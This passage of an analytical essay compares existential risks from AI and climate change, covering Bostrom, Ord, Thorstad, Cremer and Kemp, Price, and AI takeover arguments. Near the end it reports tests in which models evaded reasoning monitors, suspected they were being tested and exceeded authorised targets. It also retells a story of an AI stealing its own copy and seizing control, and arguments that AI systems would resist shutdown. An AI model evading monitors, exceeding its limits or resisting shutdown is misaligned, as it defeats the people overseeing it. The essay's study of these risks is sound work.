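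Dupuy and Grinbaum warn that people freeze when they expect an irreparable disaster. Some readers have taken the certainty of catastrophe further than Dupuy wanted. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who made the study of coming collapse popular in France, drew on his ideas, but he rejected their approach. Declerck and Macraigne (2025) think the dispute is largely a misunderstanding, as they write in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*. But if specialists can misread Dupuy's advice, a frightened public probably will too.

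### When every policy could end badly

If holding back leaves even a small danger of catastrophe, a government that looked only at worst cases would, strangely, go ahead. The worst outcome of going ahead is still a loss of 1,000 units, but the worst outcome of holding back is now a loss of 1,030, because the government could give up the benefits and suffer the catastrophe anyway. The familiar objection that strong precaution would forbid both a technology and a ban on it has the same source. A ban could also end in catastrophe, for example by stopping the research that would one day have deflected an asteroid.

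In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied that people should use worst-case choice only under certain conditions. He took three of them from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must include outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

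These conditions remove the worst absurdities. The government in the example could not use the rule if the 30 units were a poor country's best chance of cheap electricity, because it would care a great deal about the gain. But it would also have to treat a danger with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent as realistic and one of 0.01 per cent as negligible. Gardiner's rule therefore still requires a rough judgement of probability, though not an exact figure.

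Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, think even the restricted rule fails for climate policy. They criticise the philosopher Henry Shue, who used Rawls's reasoning to argue for rapid cuts in emissions. In Rawls's thought experiment one person chooses between two well-defined societies, whereas real governments do not know in enough detail how a carbon-free energy system would work. Strict policies may also bring opponents of all climate action into office, and may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that climate ethicists should give up the argument from catastrophe and compare risks in detail.

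That goes too far, because an argument from catastrophe can establish that doing nothing is unacceptable even if it can't pick the best remedy. It is strongest when the precaution is cheap, as with tracking asteroids, and weakest when every option carries a serious danger, as with reflecting sunlight to cool a dangerously hot planet. *There is no core to precaution*, a direct reply to Gardiner, doubts that any single rule can capture what careful people do and looks instead at the varied practices of navigation. For example, a navigator can slow down in fog to gain time to see a collision coming, without calculating how likely one is.

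### Nanotechnology and thinking machines

Dupuy opened his 2005 lecture with Martin Rees's estimate that humanity has even odds of survival and the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He is also listed on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American group concerned with existential risks. But he himself worried more that engineers would want to lose control of new technology than that it might go wrong.

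Dupuy and Grinbaum trace this wish to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann suggested that, above a certain level of complexity, it is simpler to build a machine than to describe everything it can do. Its builder would then face it as people face a complicated natural phenomenon. Dupuy and Grinbaum concluded that future engineers would consider themselves successful when their creations surprised them, and that people would lose control of what they made "by design" rather than through error or terrorism.

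This description was premature for nanotechnology. Dupuy and Grinbaum admitted that most of the field then consisted of new materials, whose main danger was toxicity. The description fits artificial intelligence better. Developers train an AI system on data instead of writing out its behaviour step by step, and they often learn what it can do only by testing it afterwards. But most of them would like fewer surprises, so the loss of foresight comes more from the method than from any wish to be surprised.

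In *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, a Metanexus essay on the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, Dupuy argues that the science of mind that grew out of cybernetics aimed at "the mechanization of the mind, not the humanization of the machine." People who think of the mind as a machine can hope to redesign it, and they then need more wisdom than ever to decide how to use that power. But thinking of the mind this way also makes it harder for them to see themselves as free and responsible. Dupuy's fear differs from the fear of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, and it could come true even if every machine did as its owners asked.

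For such technologies, Dupuy and Grinbaum recommend what they call ongoing normative assessment. People would keep revising their picture of the future and the standards by which they judge it, since the technology may change those standards too. They would look for a future attractive enough to work towards and keep in mind one terrible enough to avoid. Dupuy and Grinbaum do not say who would carry out the assessment, or what finding would oblige anyone to stop.

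## How existential-risk studies calculate, and why they rank AI above climate change

Most existential-risk researchers would agree with Dupuy that nobody has an objective probability for an unprecedented catastrophe. They make an estimate anyway and use it to calculate an expected loss, often counting all future generations. This lets them compare the risks from asteroids, viruses and computer programs. Their estimates rank AI far above climate change, although climate change is already killing people and no AI system has come close to ending humanity.

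### Counting future lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines the probability of an existential risk as the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence available now. His example is a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell should treat the cave as unsafe, even if it turns out to be empty.

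He starts his account of the size of the loss with a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could have descendants for another billion years.

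Bostrom calculated the value of a small reduction in existential risk. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If a project lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, it is worth as much as saving 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, which is 100 million.

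He considers this a conservative case. He estimates that there could be at least 10⁵² lives if humanity settled other star systems and most minds ran on computers. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures in fact give a result ten billion times larger. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because almost any numbers of this size would support it, and that is a reason to be wary of the method.

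Bostrom concludes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should usually try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this principle maxipok and offers it as a rule of thumb, since he accepts that people have other moral aims. But he objects to altruists spending their limited money on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

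The calculation assumes that the value of lives can be added up and that a future life counts as much as a present one. Many philosophers reject one or both assumptions. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad grants them for the sake of argument and disputes the arithmetic. He points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to fill Bostrom's billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of doing so, it would need a risk below about two in a million in every century. Researchers in the field often put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. An increase in the chance of survival that looks tiny over the whole future therefore requires people to cut the risk in each century by a factor of about a hundred thousand, including in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

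Suppose existential risk is one in six in every century, and people today can reduce it only in this century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five more. With Bostrom's population of a billion, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save an expected 60 or so lives, instead of 100 million.

Thorstad applied similar corrections to a published estimate for a 250-billion-dollar programme against biological threats. The most favourable version of the estimate put the cost at between 13 cents and 5 dollars for each year of life saved. When he assumed that total existential risk was 20 per cent a century and that the programme would reduce risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between 250 and 1,000 dollars. The best global health charities save a year of life for about 100 dollars.

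Thorstad's argument implies, oddly, that pessimism about the future weakens the case for protecting it, because the more dangerous later centuries are, the less humanity gains by surviving this one. Bostrom's large numbers apply only if the danger is temporary. Ord thinks it could be, and hopes that humanity will reach a lasting state of low risk, which he calls existential security.

Some people in the field expect AI to secure humanity's long future. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes dangers that build up year after year, such as asteroid impacts, from dangers that come with a single transition. He puts superintelligent AI in the second group, because a system that shared human goals could then remove the other dangers. On this view, AI is both the greatest threat to the long future and the likeliest means of securing it. Hardly anyone expects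 as much of climate policy, so the calculation favours work on AI even before anyone has estimated a probability.

The case for preventing extinction does not depend on the distant future. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, more than died in the Second World War. This argument is better for most audiences because it requires no view about people who may never exist.

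It also gives climate change more weight in the comparison, because a death from heat then counts as much as a death in an extinction. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that rising temperatures would cause about 83 million additional deaths by 2100 if emissions stayed high. A 1 per cent chance of extinction corresponds to roughly the same number of expected deaths. Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI corresponds to about 800 million, so AI still ranks higher, but the ranking now depends almost entirely on whether that probability is roughly right.

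### Ord's estimates

Ord published the field's best-known set of probabilities in *The Precipice* in 2020. These are some of them.

| Danger | Chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
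| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Ord meant each figure to give only the right order of magnitude. He also allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. If they made none, he thought the total risk would be closer to one in three.

Toby Ord reached his figure for AI in two steps. He estimated about an even chance that people would build systems more capable than themselves at nearly everything within the century, and roughly a one-in-five chance that this would end in existential catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers gave some support for the first estimate. The second relied mainly on arguments about how such systems might behave, and he admitted in *The Precipice* that AI was "the most speculative case for a major risk".

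Ord looked for a way climate change could make the whole planet uninhabitable. He considered a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away, and large releases of methane from frozen ground and the sea floor. He concluded that even if the Earth warmed by 20°C, many coastal and upland areas would stay cool enough to live in. Because he found no known mechanism that would wipe out humanity, his one-in-a-thousand estimate mostly covers mechanisms nobody has thought of.

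The two figures therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. Scientists have studied warming for decades and have ruled out most of the ways it might kill everyone. Nobody can do the same for machines that do not yet exist. Under this method, a well-understood danger tends to score lower than an equally dangerous but poorly understood one. That may be reasonable, since ignorance is a reason for caution, but part of the hundredfold gap between AI and climate change exists because people know more about climate change.

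When Ord reviewed his estimates in 2024, he gave no new figures because he did not think any had moved far, but he thought the climate risk had fallen. Many of the direst predictions came from a scenario with very high emissions, and the world was clearly no longer on that path. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. When Ord wrote the book, they thought it was probably between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has since put it at 2.5 to 4°C, and thinks it is 95 per cent likely to be below 5°C. Ord called only the fall in expected emissions an achievement, because the narrower range meant that the climate had probably never been as sensitive as people feared.

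On AI, he saw changes that lowered the risk and others that raised it. The new language models were trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they had far more information about human values than the game-playing programs he had worried about in 2020. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously. But the largest technology companies were now racing one another, and he feared that they would cut corners. In November 2025, on the podcast *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), he was more troubled by the systems themselves, because developers had begun to reward them for completing tasks and some had learned to deceive their testers. He called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now", but stressed that capable people in the field still thought it overblown.

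### Surveys and forecasts

Ord is one philosopher, but others have surveyed larger groups. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The median answer was 5 per cent for most versions of the question. McAleese gives the same median for a survey from 2016, so the typical researcher's view had hardly changed during seven years of rapid progress.

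The survey is strong evidence that some people in the field share the worry, but weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is. People who build AI systems know how the systems work but have no special record of predicting what societies will do with them. The respondents also probably do not hold very definite views, since a change in the wording of the question moves the result by more than ten percentage points.

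In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method. It had specialists and "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well, argue with one another for several months. Neither group persuaded the other. By the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

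In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. This is a reason to distrust the lower estimates of danger if they depended on slow progress. But participants who had predicted progress well were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others, so their accuracy so far can't be used to tell whose estimates of the risk by the end of the century are better.

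The most recent estimates are much higher and come from a much narrower group. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability that humans would die out or permanently lose control of their future before 2100. The median was 25 per cent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95. People who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it, so few of them are invited to such meetings. The estimates also cover loss of control as well as extinction, and at least one respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10 per cent.

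These estimates differ by a factor of more than sixty. Even the lowest, 0.38 per cent, is nearly four times Ord's figure for climate change. Someone who accepts Ord's figure can therefore share the superforecasters' doubts about AI and still consider it more likely than climate change to cause human extinction.

### What the climate figure leaves out

Climate change scores low mainly because extinction requires everyone to die. Warming could ruin harvests across the tropics and flood coastal cities but still leave hundreds of millions of people alive in cooler places. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider direct extinction from climate change very unlikely.

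Some extreme outcomes are still possible. In one model, the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times its present level, and this adds another 8°C of warming. The modellers stress how uncertain the model is, and the world would have to burn fossil fuels for a very long time to reach that level.

Ord's low figure for climate change also depends on how he classifies disasters. He uses the term "risk factor" for anything that makes other catastrophes more likely. Suppose drought in South Asia helped to start a war between India and Pakistan, and smoke from burning cities then caused a worldwide famine. Ord would list this disaster under nuclear war in his table. This avoids counting the same deaths twice, but the figure for climate change then covers only what warming does on its own.

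Nobody has measured how much climate change adds to the other dangers, but the amount could be large. If a stable climate would remove a tenth of Ord's total risk of one in six, climate change would be responsible for about 1.7 percentage points, seventeen times the figure he lists for it. AI would still rank higher, at 10 points, but its risk would be about six times that of climate change instead of a hundred times. AI can also add to other dangers, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, so a full account of indirect effects would raise both figures.

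### *Climate Endgame*

The strongest scientific case for taking the worst climate outcomes more seriously came from within existential-risk studies. In 2022, Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Climate Endgame* with ten colleagues, including Timothy Lenton, Latour's co-author on *Gaia 2.0*. They asked whether climate change could cause societies to collapse worldwide or even eventually drive humans extinct, and argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the question.

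Kemp and his colleagues described how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could make one another worse, and how a society weakened by one disaster could fail to cope with the next. They did not expect heat alone to kill everyone. In one scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. They proposed a research programme to study how such pressures combine, and gave no probability of extinction. The paper therefore shows that Ord's estimate of one in a thousand rests on too little research, but not that the true figure is higher.

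The main published objection came from Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie, who warned against overstating catastrophic climate risks as well as understating them. They argued that researchers already relied too much on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, and that dwelling on catastrophe could do harm. Kemp and his colleagues answered that extreme risks were still neglected. They added that even moderate emissions could cause high warming if the climate was more sensitive than expected, and that the damage would depend on how fragile societies were as well as on the temperature. Two legal scholars, J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig, were more sympathetic and wanted scientists to design extreme scenarios that governments could use for planning.

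Burgess and his colleagues were right about emissions, and Ord's review relies on the same change. But researchers can use an unlikely scenario often and still know little about how it would affect food supplies and governments. Most of the studies Burgess and his colleagues had in mind estimate one kind of damage at a time, while Kemp and his colleagues were asking what happens when several kinds occur together.

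Later work on tipping points has strengthened part of their case. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in the climate system keeps itself going. In September 2022, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues concluded that six tipping points become likely at between 1.5 and 2°C of warming, including the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. In 2025, an international group that included Lenton reported that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that in climate models run beyond 2100, the Atlantic currents that carry heat to northern Europe almost shut down in every model with high emissions, and in some with moderate or low emissions.

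These findings weaken the reassurance that Ord took from lower forecasts of warming. When he posted his review online, a reader similarly objected that the IPCC had also lowered its estimates of the temperatures at which serious harm begins. The reader still expected the lower forecasts of warming to matter more, which is probably right for extinction. The large ice sheets would take centuries or longer to melt, and nobody has shown how the loss of the Atlantic currents could kill people on every continent. That loss could still ruin much of the land where the world grows wheat and maize. Tipping points make famine and collapse more likely, but an estimate of existential risk gives those little weight unless humanity never recovers.

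### The techno-utopian approach

A year before *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, who was then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, attacked the field's methods in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates existential-risk studies, and that it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and this form of longtermism holds that effects on the far future usually decide what people ought to do now.

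Cremer and Kemp think the field's definitions reflect these values. Bostrom's 2013 definition, like his 2002 scheme, covers contented societies that never reach advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put those societies in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Ord's definition is more open, since it refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then take time to work out what that potential is, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what it consists of. They add that protecting it involves choosing between values. For instance, a transhumanist would see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else might see it as a precaution.

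The objection is sound for futures in which people survive, but much weaker when applied to extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that people with very different values would want to avoid extinction, and they suggest studying it separately from which futures are best. That would be an improvement, and it would remove Bostrom's 10⁵² lives from the discussion. It would not by itself change the ranking of AI above climate change, because an estimate of which is more likely to kill everyone does not depend on whether one values space travel.

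Cremer and Kemp also criticize how the field models danger. Most of its best-known books discuss one hazard per chapter, while climate scientists and disaster planners also study who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what harm the response might do. Their example is a scheme to reflect sunlight, which does not look like a global catastrophe on its own but could lead to one if a war or a large volcanic eruption stopped it for years. Ord's table does not include this kind of disaster.

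They think this method leads researchers to rank AI above climate change, and they write that a field using it "will end up writing science fiction". A researcher who asks whether one hazard could kill everybody needs a complete story from cause to extinction. Such a story is easier to tell about a machine that nobody has built, because few facts can contradict it, while decades of data limit what anyone can plausibly say about the climate.

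Researchers have partly taken this advice. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review prepared for the United Nations disaster agency, Sundaram and Mani (2025) report that the field's third wave, which studies how failures spread, draws on far more disciplines than the earlier ones did. This approach is more realistic than listing hazards, but it makes them harder to rank, because a disaster with five interacting causes cannot be assigned to any one of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who takes combined dangers seriously, still thinks total extinction is "a very high bar" for several catastrophes together.

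Cremer and Kemp also object to the probabilities themselves, which look scientific to people who do not know how they were estimated. Press reports gave Ord's one in six as the chance of human extinction, although it includes catastrophes that people would survive. Multiplying such guesses by enormous values makes the problem worse, as philosophers have shown with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with a thousand quadrillion happy days. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. Anyone who always follows expected value would have to hand over the wallet.

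Defenders usually reply that the chance of disaster from AI is far too high for the comparison to apply. Cremer and Kemp agree that this would answer the problem for AI if the estimates were trustworthy, but they doubt the estimates. They suggest that researchers set a minimum standard of plausibility before multiplying. This is sensible, and similar to Gardiner's condition on worst-case reasoning, but somebody would still have to judge which dangers meet the standard.

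Cremer and Kemp also criticise the approach for tending to treat dangerous technology as inevitable. Ord's *The Precipice* recommends research into making advanced AI safe, but says much less about stopping or delaying it. Cremer and Kemp reply that governments have given up technologies before. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned the use of weather as a weapon, and research on weather weapons seems to have declined. Ord has since moved closer to their position. According to Wiblin, Ord was calling for a moratorium on superintelligence by 2026, and thought it would be very hard to justify building such a system if less than half of humanity wanted it.

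### A low bar for large dangers

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, defends the attention given to AI without relying on exact probabilities or future generations. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) starts from a rule that safety engineers follow: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was answering a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI was already causing harm.

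His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were "appalled" by the advice, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had been aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers thought the risk was about one in a hundred.

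Price uses the case to answer the complaint about weak probabilities. The engineers had no long series of cold launches to learn from either, so they had to rely on judgement. People who must decide whether to go ahead seldom have anything better, and waiting for better numbers is also a decision. He adds that those who dismiss the danger from AI need to be extremely sure, because everyone may die if they are wrong, whereas people will have wasted some effort if the worriers are wrong.

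How accurate a risk estimate needs to be depends on the level of risk people accept elsewhere. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit for a technology that could threaten the whole species. An estimate of a few per cent is so far above this limit that it hardly matters whether the true figure is three times higher or ten times lower.

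The argument works well against the *Nature* editorial, which offered no evidence that the danger was small enough to dismiss. It is weaker when experts disagree about whether a danger is real. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the rocket and had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas nobody has examined a superintelligent machine. Price answers Pascal's mugging by saying that people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, but Cremer and Kemp distrust the estimates of many of the experts he relies on for AI. The superforecasters' estimate is useful here because they are among the most sceptical groups surveyed, and their 0.38 per cent is still tens of thousands of times higher than the rate for aircraft.

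Price's rule also doesn't favour AI over climate change. Ord's estimate of one in a thousand for climate change is ten thousand times the aviation limit, so anyone who uses the rule to demand research on AI must also accept the research on extreme warming that Kemp and his colleagues want. Price wants people to stop treating present and future dangers from AI as rivals for attention. But he admits that money and time are limited, and a government that can't fully fund work on two dangers above the limit has to go back to comparing estimates.

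## Arguments that AI could destroy or disempower humanity, suddenly or slowly

Two people who put the chance of AI destroying or disempowering humanity at 10 per cent may be worried about different events. One may expect a single machine to escape control and kill everyone within months. The other may expect people to hand over their work, governments and finally livelihoods to machines over several decades, without anyone intending the result.

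The sudden version is much older. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might come to dominate people. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned against giving machines purposes that differ from what people want. Nick Bostrom turned such warnings into a systematic argument, mainly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He built on informal writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

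Bostrom relied on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. In his best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills the people who might switch it off and turns their bodies into paperclips.

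In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) update the argument for systems trained on data. MIRI, whose president is Nate Soares, covers much of the same material in a shorter essay, *The Problem*.

### From a goal to a takeover

MIRI considers an AI system to have a goal if it keeps acting to bring about a particular outcome and works around obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. By this definition, the chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning, because it protects its queen, lays traps and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. Long real-world projects require the same persistence, so companies that want AI systems to carry them out have a reason to build systems with goals.

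Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to differ from the ones its developers intended. Developers let a training procedure adjust billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the system will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children. It gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which led their ancestors to nutritious food but now leads them to ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise give it a goal that produces helpful behaviour during training but not afterwards.

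In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) replies that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check progress or devised clever tests. This weakens the comparison between evolution and AI development. But the argument depends on what a system is aiming at, which developers can check much less easily than what it does.

A system with almost any long-term goal would be less likely to reach it if people switched the system off or changed its goal, so it would treat both as obstacles. More energy, materials and computing power would also help it, and people need some of the same resources to live. MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a building site. Like Stengers's Gaia, such a system would be indifferent to people.

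Optimists sometimes cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker partner. MIRI replies that horses lost their work once people had cars. A better objection is that goals can be limited. A system built to finish one report by Friday and then stop would gain little from controlling the planet, so the argument depends on AI having goals with no natural end point.

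The next claim is that people would lose the conflict. MIRI asks readers to imagine an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than anyone alive, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow the AI down, but expects it to need fewer of them and to work with very small, fast machinery.

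Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about an AI system called Sable. It steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself until it can cover the Earth with power plants. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could make each stage harder, for example by guarding the laboratories better or using simpler AI systems to monitor the powerful ones. Other capable systems might also resist a takeover.

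Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly careless. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. By 2026 AI companies and independent evaluators were testing new models for dangerous behaviour. This supports Kraus's objection, although testing helps only if the results are reliable.

The last step in the argument is that developers would not get a second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they cannot call back a space probe to repair a fault they discover after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will be in a similar position with the first system strong enough to take over, because they will have tried their methods only on weaker ones. A system that behaves well while it is too weak to seize control may behave differently once it can.

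Kraus objects that this assumes a sudden jump from systems weak enough to study safely to systems strong enough to kill everyone. If capability grows in small steps, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. Whether growth is gradual is the most important disagreement, because with enough warning people could work on all the other problems. Even with gradual growth, some system would be the first able to kill everyone, and developers in a race might not use the extra time.

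### A conclusion without a number

Ord needs a probability for each danger to rank them, but the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares is a conditional with no percentage attached. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and they present this as the direct consequence of what people know about AI and how companies behave. MIRI's essay puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively, but the figure appears once and no step of the argument uses it.

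Yudkowsky dislikes such figures. A forum post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, reproduces a thread in which he complains that people exchange their "p(doom)", their personal probability of disaster, like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He argues that the figure leaves out what people will do about the danger, and that two people may give the same figure for entirely different reasons. He would rather ask them for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that numbers let people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, and another that a policy usually lowers a risk without removing it.

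The argument still requires great confidence in each of four claims: that goals will go wrong, that a system with the wrong goals will seek power, that it will be able to win, and that nobody will get a second try. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 41 per cent. For that probability to reach 90 per cent, each claim has to be about 97 per cent likely. Yudkowsky has at times been surer than that. According to Kraus, he told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. A reader who puts the probability at 41 per cent rejects the book's certainty but still has good reason to want superintelligence delayed.

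### Tests of models in 2026

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for misbehaviour. In September 2026 Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, relied less on written reasoning than earlier models did. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" by the trend because he saw no good substitute for this kind of monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed it to. It found no sign that the model concealed its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

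Other results were more reassuring. After a security incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when run without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions across OpenAI's tests as a whole.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. According to Transformer, Astra voiced this suspicion much more often than Sol, and the true rate may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. The independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests of Astra less valuable.

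These findings support two claims in the takeover argument: that developers may be losing one of their few ways to see what a system is aiming at, and that a test may not predict what a model will do outside it. The findings are not evidence that any model has a lasting goal of its own or seeks power. Astra evaded its monitors mostly when testers told it to, which is very different from scheming without instruction. The tests also did not measure whether a machine could defeat humanity, so they make one route to extinction more plausible without showing how likely it is.

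### The perfect storm

People who thought superintelligence was remote still had reasons to connect AI with existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that existing AI could be a risk factor in Ord's sense, by making other catastrophes more likely. The belief that the United States and China are in an AI arms race, for instance, could discourage cooperation on other dangers and make war more likely. Large technology companies could also pressure governments that tried to regulate them. In 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a proposed law.

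Kasirzadeh goes further and describes how such harms could add up to a catastrophe. She calls the takeover argument the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large event destroys humanity or its prospects. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. AI ethics researchers already study the harms she describes, but others usually keep them separate from existential risk.

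Her scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040 and named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. AI assistants influence people by adapting to each person's responses, and fake recordings are so common that people can no longer settle what happened. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous germs. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves because they assume somebody is listening.

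Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments have failed to raise enough tax to support the people who lost them. The richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, which fight each other with automated sanctions and digital blockades.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

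The scenario shows well how a damaged society might turn an accident into a disaster. It illustrates Kasirzadeh's hypothesis less well, because she argues that a modest disturbance could be enough to cause a catastrophe once society is fragile, and an attack that blacks out three continents is a large disturbance. She does not say who carries out the attack. A reader could fairly object that the attackers caused the catastrophe and the earlier harms only made it worse.

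### Institutions that no longer need people

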